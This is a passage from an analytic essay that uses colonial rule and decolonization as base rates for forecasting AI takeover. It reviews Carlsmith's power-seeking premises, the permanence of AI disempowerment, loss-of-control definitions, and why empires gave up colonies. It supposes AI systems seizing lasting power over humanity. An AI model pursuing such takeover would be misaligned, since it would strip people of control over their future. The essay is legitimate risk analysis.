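|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Yes | 15 billion |
| 1939 | Yes | 23 billion |
| 1975 | No | 27 billion |
| 2026 | No | 27 billion |

A yes-or-no score for 2026 records no loss, although the 27 billion years happened. Independence did not reduce that total, but it stopped it from growing. If British rule had lasted until today, with the same population growth, the total would be well over 100 billion.

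Ending the count at the peak of colonial rule causes a different error, because it ignores how long people had been colonized. About 29 percent of humanity lived under colonial rule in 1939, but that share would be the same whether they had been under it for five years or three hundred.

Person-years are a seriously flawed measure of harm because killing people lowers the total. The Herero who died in 1904 added no person-years after that, so a ruler that exterminated its subjects would have a lower total than one that taxed them. Deaths therefore need to be counted separately. The formula also counts a year in the Congo Free State, where Leopold's agents used forced labour and mass violence, the same as a year in Ghana just before independence. Giving harsher years more weight would help, but someone has to choose the weights, and the unweighted result should be shown too.

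### Why permanence matters

A long period of AI rule could be among the worst things that ever happened without being an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Bales quotes, covers both extinction and events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential for a desirable future. A century of brutal AI rule might not meet either definition if people fully recovered afterward.

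The reverse is also possible. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. People would then have no say in most of what civilization became. On some views that would be a catastrophe, even with no person-years of harsh rule.

Regaining control may not restore everything a people lost, either. Namibia's independence gave the Herero a vote, but others still own much of the farmland that German settlers seized. Decolonization is good evidence that a people can regain control, but weaker evidence that they also regain their original prospects.

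Carlsmith builds permanence into his argument, which has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% |
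| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these is about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He warned that the numbers were unstable and would be higher for later deadlines.

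The 40 percent in the fifth premise covers both the loss of power and its permanence. It could come, for instance, from a 50 percent chance of disempowerment and an 80 percent chance that disempowerment would be permanent. If the second figure were 20 percent, the fifth premise would fall to 10 percent and the overall estimate would fall from about 5 percent to 1.3 percent. Carlsmith explains his 40 percent by discussing whether the damage would spread to all of humanity, and he doesn't mention recovery afterwards. Conquests like those of Cortés are evidence about the chance of losing power, but not about whether the loss is permanent.

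Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to see the claims "falsified or confirmed" in their lifetimes. A recovery by 2070 would prove the fifth premise, about permanence, false, but nobody could confirm that premise by then. People living under AI rule in 2070 could not confirm that it would never end, and extinction, though permanent, would leave no one to confirm it.

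Bales allows that disempowerment might be temporary, for example if AI systems eventually became so capable that they no longer needed human labour or feared human resistance. So the claim that disempowerment would be permanent needs a separate argument.

The colonial record can at least put limits on the share of cases that are permanent. The lower limit is the share known to be final, and the upper limit adds every case that is still open. The 110 territories under foreign rule in 1939 give these limits:

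| End date | Still under rule | Lowest possible share never freed | Highest possible share never freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 110 | 0% | 100% |
| 1975 | 31 | 0% | 28% |
| 2026 | 17 | 0% | 15% |

At the peak date the limits allow any share from zero to 100 percent, so a count that stops there cannot show permanence, however many territories are under rule. For territories, the lower limit stays at zero because land cannot be destroyed as a people can. Among the ten peoples scored earlier, the destruction of the Beothuk puts the lower limit at 10 percent. The upper limit is 40 percent, or 70 percent if absorption does not count as regaining control.

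Official definitions of losing control of AI differ on how permanent the loss must be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and that loss could be brief. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Whether such a path exists is a judgment made at the time, like Kokotajlo's test of whether resistance is still realistic, and it can be wrong in the same way.

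Stix and colleagues rate loss of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This is sensible because a loss can be mild but lasting, or terrible but short. But when they plotted twelve scenarios from the literature, they used the same estimate of economic damage for both ratings, so their graph cannot show the difference. They also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, and their example of "strict" loss of control is extinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the strict category as high in both severity and persistence, which could include permanent rule over survivors.

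*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) emphasizes recovery and argues that it is possible only if people have systems at every level that can absorb failures and rebuild. Morocco's monarchy is a colonial example of such a system, since it outlasted the French protectorate and took over when French rule ended.

### An early attempt to vary the horizon

The 2023 exercise by Freitas-Groff is an early attempt to show how forecasts about AI change with the time allowed. These are three of his weighted arithmetic means:

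| Measure | Ten years | Fifty years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resources a newly dominant species takes | 1.5% | 6% | 12% |
| Share of resources governments and corporations control | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that a major technology transforms the world | 15% | 14% | 14% |

For the species class, he started with measures of human dominance, such as the share of land that people use. He also divided these by the number of great ape or primate species, because other intelligent animals have taken over very little. The choice of average affects the result here even more than the horizon does. The eventual figure is 12 percent as an arithmetic mean but about 0.03 percent as a geometric mean, which gives much more weight to very small estimates.

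The ten-year and fifty-year figures for species come from assumptions about timing, not from observations at those dates. AI may act much faster than people, so Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to ordinary clock time and half to time measured by computation. In clock time, he assumed that a new species takes essentially nothing in its first fifty years. In computation time, he assumed that AI would have its full effect within fifty years and about 22 percent of it within ten. The fifty-year figure is therefore half the eventual one, and would change with different weights.

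Colonial contact is not among his main classes, but he considered using data on vanishing indigenous peoples as evidence about extinction, including a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will die out. He decided against it because much of the data reflects absorption or assimilation, the same problem that makes the Asante hard to score.

In the species class, a longer horizon means more resources for the dominant party. But the share of humanity under colonial rule rose for centuries and then fell from about 29 percent to almost nothing within a few decades, so a longer horizon can raise or lower the figure for a colonial class.

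Anyone who rescales colonial timelines for AI would also have to choose which events to speed up. AI systems might complete in months a conquest that took Europeans decades, but the people under their rule would still live through ordinary years. A forecast that measures the takeover by computation should still count person-years in calendar time.

The deadline by which a catastrophe must begin is separate from the end date for observing what follows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 22 experts and forecasters debated the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The disagreement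 about AI's danger is therefore partly about timing. Neither the 2100 deadline nor the 1,000-year one determines how long people would have to live under AI rule before anyone could call it permanent.

### A template for reporting a colonial base rate

Anyone who cites a colonial base rate in an argument about AI should report five things with the rate. The example uses the territories under foreign rule in 1939.

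| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one case, and how cases entered the list | 110 territories: 93 present-day states and the UN's 17 remaining territories |
| Outcome | The event that counts, and any borderline results | The territory became a sovereign state, whoever governed it afterwards |
| End date | The day the count stops, and the reason for choosing it | 31 December 1975, after the main wave of independence |
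| Weighting | Whether each case counts equally or by population, and the population's date | Each territory counts once |
| Open cases | How many cases had no final outcome at the end date | 31 territories still under rule |

In a sentence, this becomes "Of 110 territories under foreign rule in 1939, 72 percent were sovereign states by the end of 1975, counting each territory once, and the other 28 percent were still under foreign rule." For a claim about harm, the outcome would be person-years or deaths, as in "People in British India lived about 27 billion person-years under British rule between 1857 and 1947, not counting the years lost by those who died early."

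## Why ruling powers gave up their colonies

Of the 110 territories under foreign rule in 1939, 79 were sovereign states by the end of 1975. Few of them had beaten the ruling power in battle. Thomas and Thompson (2018) point out in *Rethinking Decolonization* that colonial rulers nearly always had the stronger forces. An explanation therefore mostly has to account for why governments that could have stayed longer decided to leave. Strang found that the main causes lay outside the colony, which narrows the possibilities a little, but several outside causes were at work in the same thirty years.

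### When ruling a territory pays

In *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development*, Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner (2011) explain the rise and end of empires by the costs and gains of conquest.

1. A new military advantage makes conquest cheap, as steamships and machine guns did in nineteenth-century Africa.
2. The advantage decays. Weapons and methods spread, and as the ruling country grows richer, its soldiers and officials cost more.
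3. Economic development lowers the return on seized land and minerals, because more of a rich country's income comes from skills, firms and technology.
4. Open trade removes the need to own markets and sources of supply.

A single inequality can hold all four steps, though it simplifies their argument. Ruling a territory pays as long as

R − T > wF/m

R is what the ruling power earns from the territory by governing it, and T is what it could earn there by trade and investment alone. F is the number of soldiers and officials needed to hold the territory without any military advantage, and w is the cost of each. m is the military advantage, so an m of 10 means one person can do the work of ten. In the invented example below, F is 200 and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

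| Change | R − T | wF/m | Does rule pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At conquest (R = 100, T = 20, w = 1, m = 10) | 80 | 20 | Yes |
| Weapons and methods spread (m = 4) | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| Soldiers and officials cost more (w = 1.5) | 80 | 75 | Yes |
| Land and minerals yield less (R = 90) | 70 | 75 | No |
| Trade opens (T = 60) | 30 | 75 | No |

None of these changes would have ended colonial rule by itself. Here, the smallest change is decisive when combined with the others, and an observer might easily mistake it for the whole cause.

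The first two steps are cyclical. They can explain why Rome or the Mongols expanded and then lost ground, and why another empire usually followed, since someone else would eventually gain a new advantage. The last two steps run in one direction as long as development and trade continue. Gartzke and Rohner use them to explain why nobody replaced the European empires after 1945. In the last row of the example, restoring the original military advantage would only bring the ruling power back to breaking even.

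The order in which the empires ended fits the theory fairly well. The United States, the richest ruling power, legislated for Philippine independence in the 1930s and granted it in 1946, while Portugal, one of the poorest, held on to its empire until the mid-1970s. The theory also fits the 1930s, when Japan and Italy sought territory as the Depression closed markets and the large empires raised tariffs against outsiders. Cooper (2013) observes in *Out of Empire* that Germany and Japan flourished without colonies after the war because they no longer feared that a rival empire would monopolize resources or markets.

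But the test is weak because there were only a handful of ruling powers. Portugal was also a dictatorship that did not have to face voters over its colonial wars, so poverty may not be why it held on to its colonies.

The timing is harder to explain. Western European incomes rose gradually for more than a century, but the yearly chance of colonial rule ending jumped about twentyfold between the interwar years and the quarter-century after 1950. The inequality can partly explain this, because a gradual change can cause a sudden exit once costs exceed returns, and many colonies could have reached that point together. But that explanation would fit almost any date, so something else is needed to explain why the exits came when they did.

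Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) disputes the claim that economic development makes conquest less profitable. He found that a ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal from an industrial society, as Nazi Germany did from occupied France, because modern economies make people easier to monitor and coerce. If he is right, development lowers the return on conquest mainly for rulers unwilling to be that ruthless.

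Fazal's work on state death showed that outright conquest of states became rare after 1945. Dan Altman (2020) found that attempts to seize territory continued but shifted from whole countries to small pieces of land that the attacker hoped to take without a war. This pattern fits Gartzke and Rohner's argument, since a whole country is expensive to govern, but it fits equally well with the explanation that governments enforce a rule against abolishing states more strictly than the rule against moving borders.

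The inequality also implies that conquest would become profitable again if one state gained a large military advantage that others could not quickly copy, or could hold territory with far fewer paid people. The same would be true if land or minerals became much more valuable, or if trade closed so that owning a source of supply was again the only safe way to use it. Two or more of these changes together would be more dangerous than any one of them.

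### War and debt

The Second World War is the obvious candidate for what triggered decolonization. Britain ended the war owing more than £3 billion to other countries, including over £1 billion to India, and needed an American loan of $3.75 billion to pay for imports. Germany had occupied France and the Netherlands. In Southeast Asia, Japan had driven out the Dutch, the British and the Americans within a few months, and in March 1945 it also overthrew the French administration in Indochina, which it had left in place until then. Cooper writes that France and the Netherlands in effect had to recolonize their possessions in the region, against nationalist movements that had already moved into the power vacuum.

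Exhaustion after the war explains why the ruling powers gave up their colonies in Asia much better than it explains why they left Africa. Britain and France first responded to losing Asia by trying to get more out of their African colonies, which they hoped would earn dollars by exporting raw materials. Smith and Jeppesen (2017), in *Britain, France and the Decolonization of Africa*, likewise describe governments that came out of the war more determined to reinvigorate their African empires. Most of Africa became independent around 1960, when Western Europe was richer than it had ever been.

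The First World War also makes it hard to explain decolonization by the damage of war alone. It left the victors exhausted and in debt, yet they came out of it with larger empires. Portugal stayed neutral in the Second World War and still had to give up its colonies in the end. A war can remove a ruling power from a colony or make it too poor to return, but these effects don't explain why rich countries left colonies they had never lost.

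### The price of reform

Cooper argues that ruling powers gave up their colonies partly because of their attempt to improve colonial rule. Strikes and riots spread through the British Caribbean and parts of British Africa in the late 1930s, and officials decided that the problem was empire-wide and needed money from London. In 1940 Britain dropped the doctrine that colonies should pay for themselves, and France did the same in 1946. That year France also made everyone in its overseas territories a citizen, but it did not give them all the same political rights.

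Citizenship gave Africans a standard for judging their treatment. Railway workers in French West Africa struck for up to five months in 1947–48. After a six-year debate and a general strike, the French parliament passed a labour code that gave workers a 40-hour week, paid vacations and collective bargaining. By 1956 they also had family allowances in private employment. That year a French minister complained that citizenship had come to mean "equality in standard of living". Taxpayers in France would have had to pay for much of that equality.

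To avoid paying for African workers' demands, France passed a law in 1956 that gave each African territory its own elected government and budget. After that, workers who wanted more had to ask a government that depended on local taxes. Cooper calls this a Faustian bargain for African politicians, who gained real power but lost their claim on French resources.

British officials made a similar calculation. In 1957 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan asked for an estimate of the advantages of keeping or losing each colony. The results were mixed, but the study concluded that delaying independence for selfish reasons, once a country was ready, would do Britain more economic harm than a friendly handover. In this account, officials considered whether the colonies were worth the money and the ill will, not whether Britain could hold them by force.

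This looks like Gartzke and Rohner's theory, with the important difference that costs rose because colonized people made claims that the ruling powers' own promises had made possible. Portugal promised much less and kept its colonies longer, and Cooper thinks this was no accident, since the reforming part of empire proved the most vulnerable. He also doubts that the officials' calculations were objective. Exports, schools and roads in British Africa were all growing in the late 1950s, but the Cabinet's papers from 1957 to 1959 were gloomy because Africa had not developed as planners in the 1940s had imagined.

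### The superpowers and the United Nations

The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the European empires in principle. Their most famous intervention came in 1956, after Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt to recover the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw, and the Soviet Union threatened to use force. Britain gave in within days, and France had to follow.

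American policy on decolonization was inconsistent. By 1954 the United States was paying most of the cost of France's war in Indochina because France's opponents were communist. It also put fairly little pressure on Portugal, a NATO member that let American aircraft use a base in the Azores. A ruling power that could present its opponents as communists had a good chance of American help. Soviet support for independence movements supplied the rebels, but it could also lead the United States to fund their rulers.

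Thomas and Thompson caution against treating decolonization as a by-product of the Cold War. Colonial conflicts usually began before the superpowers' rivalry and drew the superpowers in, and the struggle over empire continued after the Cold War ended.

The United Nations had little power to force colonial powers out. Britain and France could veto any Security Council resolution, though the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal could not. The UN did provide a permanent audience for disputes over colonial rule, and its membership grew from 51 in 1945 to 99 at the end of 1960, with many of the new members from Asia and Africa. Each newly independent member added a vote against the remaining empires, which is one way decolonization could speed itself up.

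### Indonesia, 1945–49

American pressure supposedly had its greatest effect in Indonesia. In *Beyond the Pale*, the concluding volume of a large Dutch research programme, Kemperman, Keizer and colleagues (2022) describe a recurring pattern of foreign pressure followed by Dutch concessions, and write that Washington threatened to end Marshall aid, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe. But Van der Eng (1988) argues in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49* that neither the offer of this aid nor the apparent threat to stop it prevented the Dutch from attacking the Indonesian Republic.

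| Outside pressure | What the Dutch did next |
|---|---|
| Britain, whose troops were in Indonesia, keeps new Dutch troops out for months in 1945–46 | Open talks in March 1946 and recognize the Republic's de facto authority in November |
| The United States offers Marshall aid, June 1947 | Launch an offensive in July |
| The Security Council condemns the offensive and the United States mediates | Stop fighting and sign a truce agreement in January 1948 |
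| The United States warns about aid, December 1948 | Launch a second offensive that month and capture the Republic's leaders |
| The United States suspends aid for Indonesia, and the Security Council demands the leaders' return to their capital | End the offensive but do not restore the Republic's government |
| The United States refuses arms aid without a settlement, March 1949 | Begin talks in April and reach an agreement on 7 May |

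General warnings about money did not prevent either offensive. The suspension of December 1948 was also limited. It covered only the aid for Indonesia, and the Americans had already authorized $61 million of the $64 million set aside for that aid, according to a summary of van der Eng's article by the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre. Deliveries continued, and the Netherlands kept its own aid.

In March 1949 the Dutch risked losing American aid and weapons over Indonesia. Wiebes and Zeeman (1985) explain in *Stikker, Indonesië en het Noordatlantisch verdrag* that Senator Owen Brewster wanted to cut off all Marshall aid to the Netherlands, and that the State Department feared his amendment would delay or even defeat the whole European programme. On 5 March an American envoy told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, not to count on weapons while Indonesia remained unsettled. The Netherlands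 was about to join the North Atlantic alliance, and would have gone without arms while all its neighbours received them.

In a telegram that month, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson (1949), wrote that the warning was no "big stick" and that his department wanted to avoid using it as direct leverage. But on 31 March he told Stikker that without a settlement there was "no chance whatever" of Congress paying for Dutch military supplies, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949). He presented this as a fact about Congress, but it put much the same pressure on a Dutch government that wanted the weapons as a threat would have.

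Stikker answered that his government might reconsider signing the North Atlantic Treaty. But at the end of the meeting he asked whether to give his speech at the signing in English or Dutch, and he signed four days later.

By then the Dutch had other reasons to settle. They held the towns but had no effective way to fight the guerrillas in the countryside, and Kemperman and colleagues conclude that the army could not win. Dutch forces had recorded about 5,300 deaths of their own, half from accidents and disease, and possibly 100,000 Indonesian soldiers and civilians had died from Dutch violence.

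The Dutch view of their own interests had also changed. By one estimate, Indonesia had directly and indirectly generated almost 14 percent of Dutch national income before the war, and in April 1947 Prime Minister Louis Beel warned that leaving would bankrupt the Netherlands. By early 1949 the influential official Hans Hirschfeld was arguing that the country could better protect its investments by negotiating an independence that guaranteed property and the transfer of profits. In terms of the inequality, he thought T had come close to R.

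American pressure affected the timing and terms of Indonesian independence more clearly than the outcome. The Dutch also faced a military deadlock, and without it they might have defied the United States a third time. American pressure depended on the Republic's opposition to communism. The Republic had put down a communist uprising in September 1948, which persuaded Washington that an independent Indonesia could be a reliable partner. Had communists led the independence movement, as they did in Vietnam, the United States might have armed the Dutch instead of pressuring them.

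### Resolution 1514 and the moral argument

On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples. The Assembly called foreign subjugation a denial of fundamental human rights and demanded immediate steps to transfer power in all territories not yet independent. It said that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delay. Eighty-nine states voted for the resolution, none voted against it, and nine abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and the United States.

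The seventeen African countries that became independent in 1960 had all done so before the vote, so the resolution did not cause that wave of independence. Strang did find that colonies were more likely to become free after the declaration, but Wimmer and Feinstein's warning applies here because many other things also changed around 1960. The vote is better evidence of how much opinion had already changed. Fifteen years earlier, several of the governments that abstained had been openly planning to stay in Africa for decades, but by 1960 none of them was willing to vote against the resolution.

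Robert Jackson, in *The Weight of Ideas in Decolonization* (1993), treats this change of standard as the main reason ruling powers gave up their colonies. Previously, a people had to convince its ruling power that it could run a modern state, but independence became a right that did not depend on ability. Jackson points out that many colonies were weak and poorly prepared when they became sovereign, so their own strength cannot explain why the ruling powers let them go. For example, Cooper quotes Britain's colonial secretary warning in 1957 of "the country disintegrating" and of administrative chaos in Nigeria, which still became independent three years later.

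In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), Neta Crawford argues that most Europeans took slavery, forced labour and colonial rule for granted for centuries, until ethical arguments made these practices seem abnormal and then illegitimate. Governments gradually wrote the new beliefs into institutions. Under the League of Nations' mandates, for instance, ruling powers had to report on the welfare of the people they governed. Once a government had justified its rule as a benefit to its subjects, critics could hold it to that claim, and Crawford thinks many did so effectively.

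In French Africa, a few thousand voters in each territory helped elect deputies to the assembly in Paris in 1945. West Africa had only ten deputies, with no army and little money behind them. Yet Cooper credits their presence with breaking the silence about forced labour, which the assembly abolished in April 1946. Their case fits Thomas and Thompson's observation that moral argument was often the best weapon available to anticolonial movements.

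Gartzke and Rohner reply that anticolonial ideas had long existed without ending colonial rule. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas denounced the conquest of the Americas in the sixteenth century. Adam Smith thought in 1776 that Britain would be better off without its American colonies, and in 1793 Jeremy Bentham urged the French to free theirs. The empires then grew for more than a hundred years. Gartzke and Rohner infer that something else must have changed, and they argue that it was the return on conquest.

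This is a good objection to the view that ideas were enough to end colonial rule, but a much weaker one to the view that they were necessary. Las Casas had to persuade a king, whereas critics in 1960 could address mass electorates, newspapers around the world and the UN General Assembly, where former colonies had votes. People can also hold an idea for a long time before acting on it, until doing so requires little sacrifice. In the inequality, moral pressure would be an added burden of ruling, which might make no difference when the profits of empire are large but could be enough to end colonial rule when they are small.

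To separate the two explanations, we would need cases where they predict different outcomes. Portugal comes closest. It faced the same norm as everyone else after 1960 but fought for well over a decade to keep its African territories, which suggests that a determined government can hold on to its colonies for quite some time if the norm is the only pressure against it. On the other hand, Gartzke and Rohner's theory would not by itself predict that rich countries would also give up dozens of small islands that cost very little to hold.

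### Algeria, 1954–62

France left Algeria after winning most of the fighting. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954, and France eventually had more than 400,000 soldiers in the country. It broke the FLN's network in Algiers in 1957, closed the Tunisian border with an electrified fence, and broke up most of the larger rebel units in the interior in 1959. The FLN's main army was then stuck in Tunisia and Morocco. France still agreed to a ceasefire and a vote on independence in March 1962.

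Algeria should have been the hardest colony to give up. France governed it as part of its own territory, about a million Europeans lived there, and prospectors found large oil and gas reserves in the Sahara in 1956. France tested its first atomic bomb there in 1960. On a simple reading of Gartzke and Rohner, finding oil should have made France more determined to stay, and for a time it did. French negotiators tried to keep the Sahara out of any settlement, which prolonged the talks.

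The cost of staying was much larger, though. President Charles de Gaulle said in April 1961 that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, and that decolonization was in France's interest and therefore its policy. He had in mind the cost of reform as well as the army's budget. To win over the roughly nine million Muslim Algerians, France had promised them equal rights and, in 1958, a five-year programme of jobs, housing and schools. If France had kept the promise of equality, about one in six of its citizens would have been Muslim Algerians, most of them very poor. If it had broken the promise, it would have needed a large army in Algeria indefinitely. Cooper observes that reform was too little and too late, and that the settlers used their political rights to stop Muslims from exercising theirs.

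The war also endangered the French state. A revolt by settlers and officers in May 1958 brought down the Fourth Republic and returned de Gaulle to power. Settlers put up barricades in Algiers in January 1960, and four retired generals attempted a coup in April 1961. By then three-quarters of voters in a referendum had backed self-determination for Algeria, and in April 1962 about 90 percent of voters in mainland France approved the peace terms. France could hold the territory, but its citizens, soldiers and settlers disagreed about what to do with it.

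International pressure probably mattered less in Algeria than in Indonesia. The FLN campaigned skilfully at the UN, which recognized Algeria's right to self-determination in December 1960, and American officials worried about the war's effect on NATO. But France had a veto in the Security Council and, by 1960, a fast-growing economy, so nobody could threaten it as Acheson had threatened the Dutch. The diplomatic campaign mattered mainly because it sustained the FLN as a government that France would eventually have to negotiate with, even after the FLN's forces inside Algeria had been badly weakened.

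The Algerian settlement resembled the one in Indonesia. French companies kept their oil rights and France kept the use of its test sites for five years, so it could expect many of the Sahara's benefits without governing it. But Indonesia seized Dutch businesses in 1957, eight years after independence, and Algeria took majority control of French oil companies in 1971, nine years after its own. Trade and contracts were a less secure substitute for rule than Hirschfeld and the French negotiators had hoped. Still, neither the Netherlands nor France tried to reconquer its former colony to recover the property, which is what Gartzke and Rohner would expect if the cost of ruling had become the main problem.

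### What people expected in 1945

Cooper warns against assuming that a world of nation-states was bound to follow because so many causes pushed the same way. He argues that few people in Africa or Europe expected or even wanted this outcome in 1945. The Pan-African Congress in Manchester that year demanded that colonial peoples control their own destiny, but its resolutions did not make clear whether they should govern themselves as separate colonies, as West Africa or as the whole continent.

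French Africa came closest to an alternative to separate independent states. In 1946 de Gaulle spoke of a federation of the 110 million people under the French flag, with France at its centre. The Senegalese politician Léopold Senghor wanted an African federation that would join France as an equal partner. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire preferred a direct link between each territory and France. Once the territories had their own governments, other leaders were reluctant to hand their new powers to a federation. Only Guinea chose immediate independence in 1958. Senegal and French Soudan formed the Mali Federation, which became independent in June 1960 and broke up within about two months.

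People wanted a federation of equals, but it may not have been possible. Cooper's evidence suggests that the French public would not have paid for it, and a cheaper federation with France in charge would have faced the same demands for equality as before. The French case does show that the old form of empire could have ended in more than one way, although the range of possible outcomes was wide in 1945 and had narrowed a good deal by 1956.

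The way a ruling power gave up its colonies affects how many outcomes are counted. French West Africa had eight territories and French Equatorial Africa had four, and each of the twelve became a separate state. If France had transferred power to the two federations instead, the same people would have left colonial rule at about the same time, but the record would show two cases of regained sovereignty rather than twelve.

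## What leverage colonized peoples had

Ruling powers compared the cost of holding a colony with what it brought in, and colonized people could change both. In the inequality R − T > wF/m, strikes and boycotts lower R, the income from governing. If local soldiers and officials refuse to serve, the ruling power has to send its own people, which raises w, the average cost per person. Rebels with modern weapons lower m, the ruling power's military advantage.

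### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson argued in a 1972 essay, *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, that empires depended on local collaborators at every stage. He used the word for soldiers, clerks, tax collectors, chiefs and merchants, without implying treachery. Ruling powers sent out few people, so they struck bargains with locals who already had authority or useful skills. A chief might collect taxes and supply labourers in return for keeping his office and getting help against rivals.

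The chief also had to keep his people's support. If the ruling power demanded too much, he lost that support and could no longer deliver anything. This limited what the ruling power could take from each bargain. When it ran out of willing and able partners, it had to leave or put far more resources into governing. Robinson could therefore apply one theory to both the beginning and the end of empire. He wanted to explain how a few European governors had managed whole societies and how "comparatively small, nationalist elites persuaded them to leave".

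In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues concede that Robinson's argument may have been partly a truism, though most earlier historians had ignored it. They think he focused too much on elites, and they also consider interpreters, guards, teachers and other people with little power. They prefer the word "cooperation" for most of these relationships, and keep "collaboration" for people who served an empire knowing it would harm their society. One such person was Ghulam Husain Khan, an official in Bengal who offered his services to the British in the 1770s, although he wrote that the East India Company's misrule was draining the province's wealth.

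Khan's choice shows a weakness in this kind of leverage. The ruling power depended on collaborators as a group, but it could usually replace any one of them, and each had private reasons to serve. A clerk who resigned in protest lost his salary, and someone else took the job. Force also kept people at work. Bührer and colleagues describe coercion and cooperation as often closely linked, because colonial governments usually responded with violence when cooperation failed.

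Colonized people could make ruling a colony much more expensive if many of them stopped working for the colonial government. Suppose that nine in ten of a colony's soldiers and officials are local people, who cost 1 unit each, and the rest come from the ruling country and cost 4 each. The average cost, w, is 1.3. If the ruling power has to replace half of the local staff with its own people, w rises to 2.65, so the cost of ruling roughly doubles even if the colony needs no extra troops.

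### Withdrawal of cooperation in India

In the early twentieth century, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service filled the senior posts in British India, which had some 300 million people. Nearly all these officials were British, but Indians did most of the work below them. The army in 1914 had about 150,000 Indian soldiers and 75,000 British ones, and Indian taxes paid for both. Counting soldiers, traders and families, Europeans made up fewer than one in 1,500 people.

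Britain had already survived one large withdrawal of Indian cooperation in 1857, when most of the Indian soldiers in its Bengal army mutinied and much of northern India rebelled with them. Britain won with the help of other Indians, especially troops from Punjab and several princes who stayed loyal. Afterwards it raised the proportion of British soldiers in the army and recruited Indians from groups it considered dependable.

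Mohandas Gandhi, who led the independence movement from 1920, reached much the same theory as Robinson more than sixty years before him. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909) he wrote that the English had not taken India and that Indians had given it to them. He proposed that Indians stop cooperating with British rule. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, ran three mass campaigns on this principle. The sailors' mutiny of 1946 broke out without the party's approval.

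| Campaign | What people withheld | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperation, 1920–22 | Attendance at government schools, courts and elections, and purchases of foreign cloth | Gandhi called it off after a crowd killed 22 policemen |
| Civil disobedience, 1930–34 | Obedience to the salt and forest laws and, in some districts, land tax | Britain jailed at least 60,000 people, and in 1935 passed a law giving elected Indians control of provincial governments |
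| Quit India, 1942 | Obedience in wartime, along with attacks on railways and telegraph lines | Britain arrested the Congress leaders at once and used more than 50 battalions to regain control |
| Naval mutiny, February 1946 | The service of about 20,000 sailors | The sailors surrendered within a week, after Indian party leaders urged them to |

None of these campaigns made India ungovernable. The government still collected most taxes, and in 1942 the police and the army mostly obeyed orders. About 2.5 million Indians volunteered for the army during the Second World War, although Congress opposed taking part without a promise of independence. These events do not fit a simple version of Robinson's theory, in which the empire falls when the colonized stop cooperating.

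Britain could no longer rely as much on Indian soldiers and officials in a future crisis. Two platoons of the Garhwal Rifles had already refused to act against an unarmed crowd in Peshawar in 1930. In late 1945 the government tried three officers of the Indian National Army, which had recruited Indian prisoners of war to fight on Japan's side. Congress politicians defended them, huge crowds protested, and the commander-in-chief cancelled their sentences of transportation for life, partly because he feared the effect on his own troops.

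The naval mutiny began at a signals school in Bombay over bad food and insulting officers, and spread to dozens of ships and shore bases. The British Cabinet had already decided in January to send three ministers to negotiate India's independence, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee announced their mission on 19 February, the day after the mutiny started. The mutiny is therefore better seen as evidence of a problem the government already knew it had than as the event that ended British rule.

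By then Indians held about half the posts in the Indian Civil Service, and during the war Britain had stopped recruiting replacements at home. In March 1947 Stafford Cripps, one of the three ministers, told the House of Commons that staying would require Britain to send many more officials and troops and commit itself to remaining for at least fifteen to twenty years. Both w and F in the inequality would have risen sharply when Britain was deep in debt. Attlee had announced two weeks earlier that Britain would leave by June 1948, and it left in August 1947.

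Indians had made their country much harder to rule, but some of the pressure on Britain was not deliberate, and no party could direct all of it. Thousands of people died in fighting between Hindus and Muslims in Calcutta in August 1946, and the violence spread to other provinces. It persuaded many officials that they would soon lose control whatever they did. When Britain divided the country into India and Pakistan the following year, between several hundred thousand and two million people died.

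### Catching up in weapons and methods

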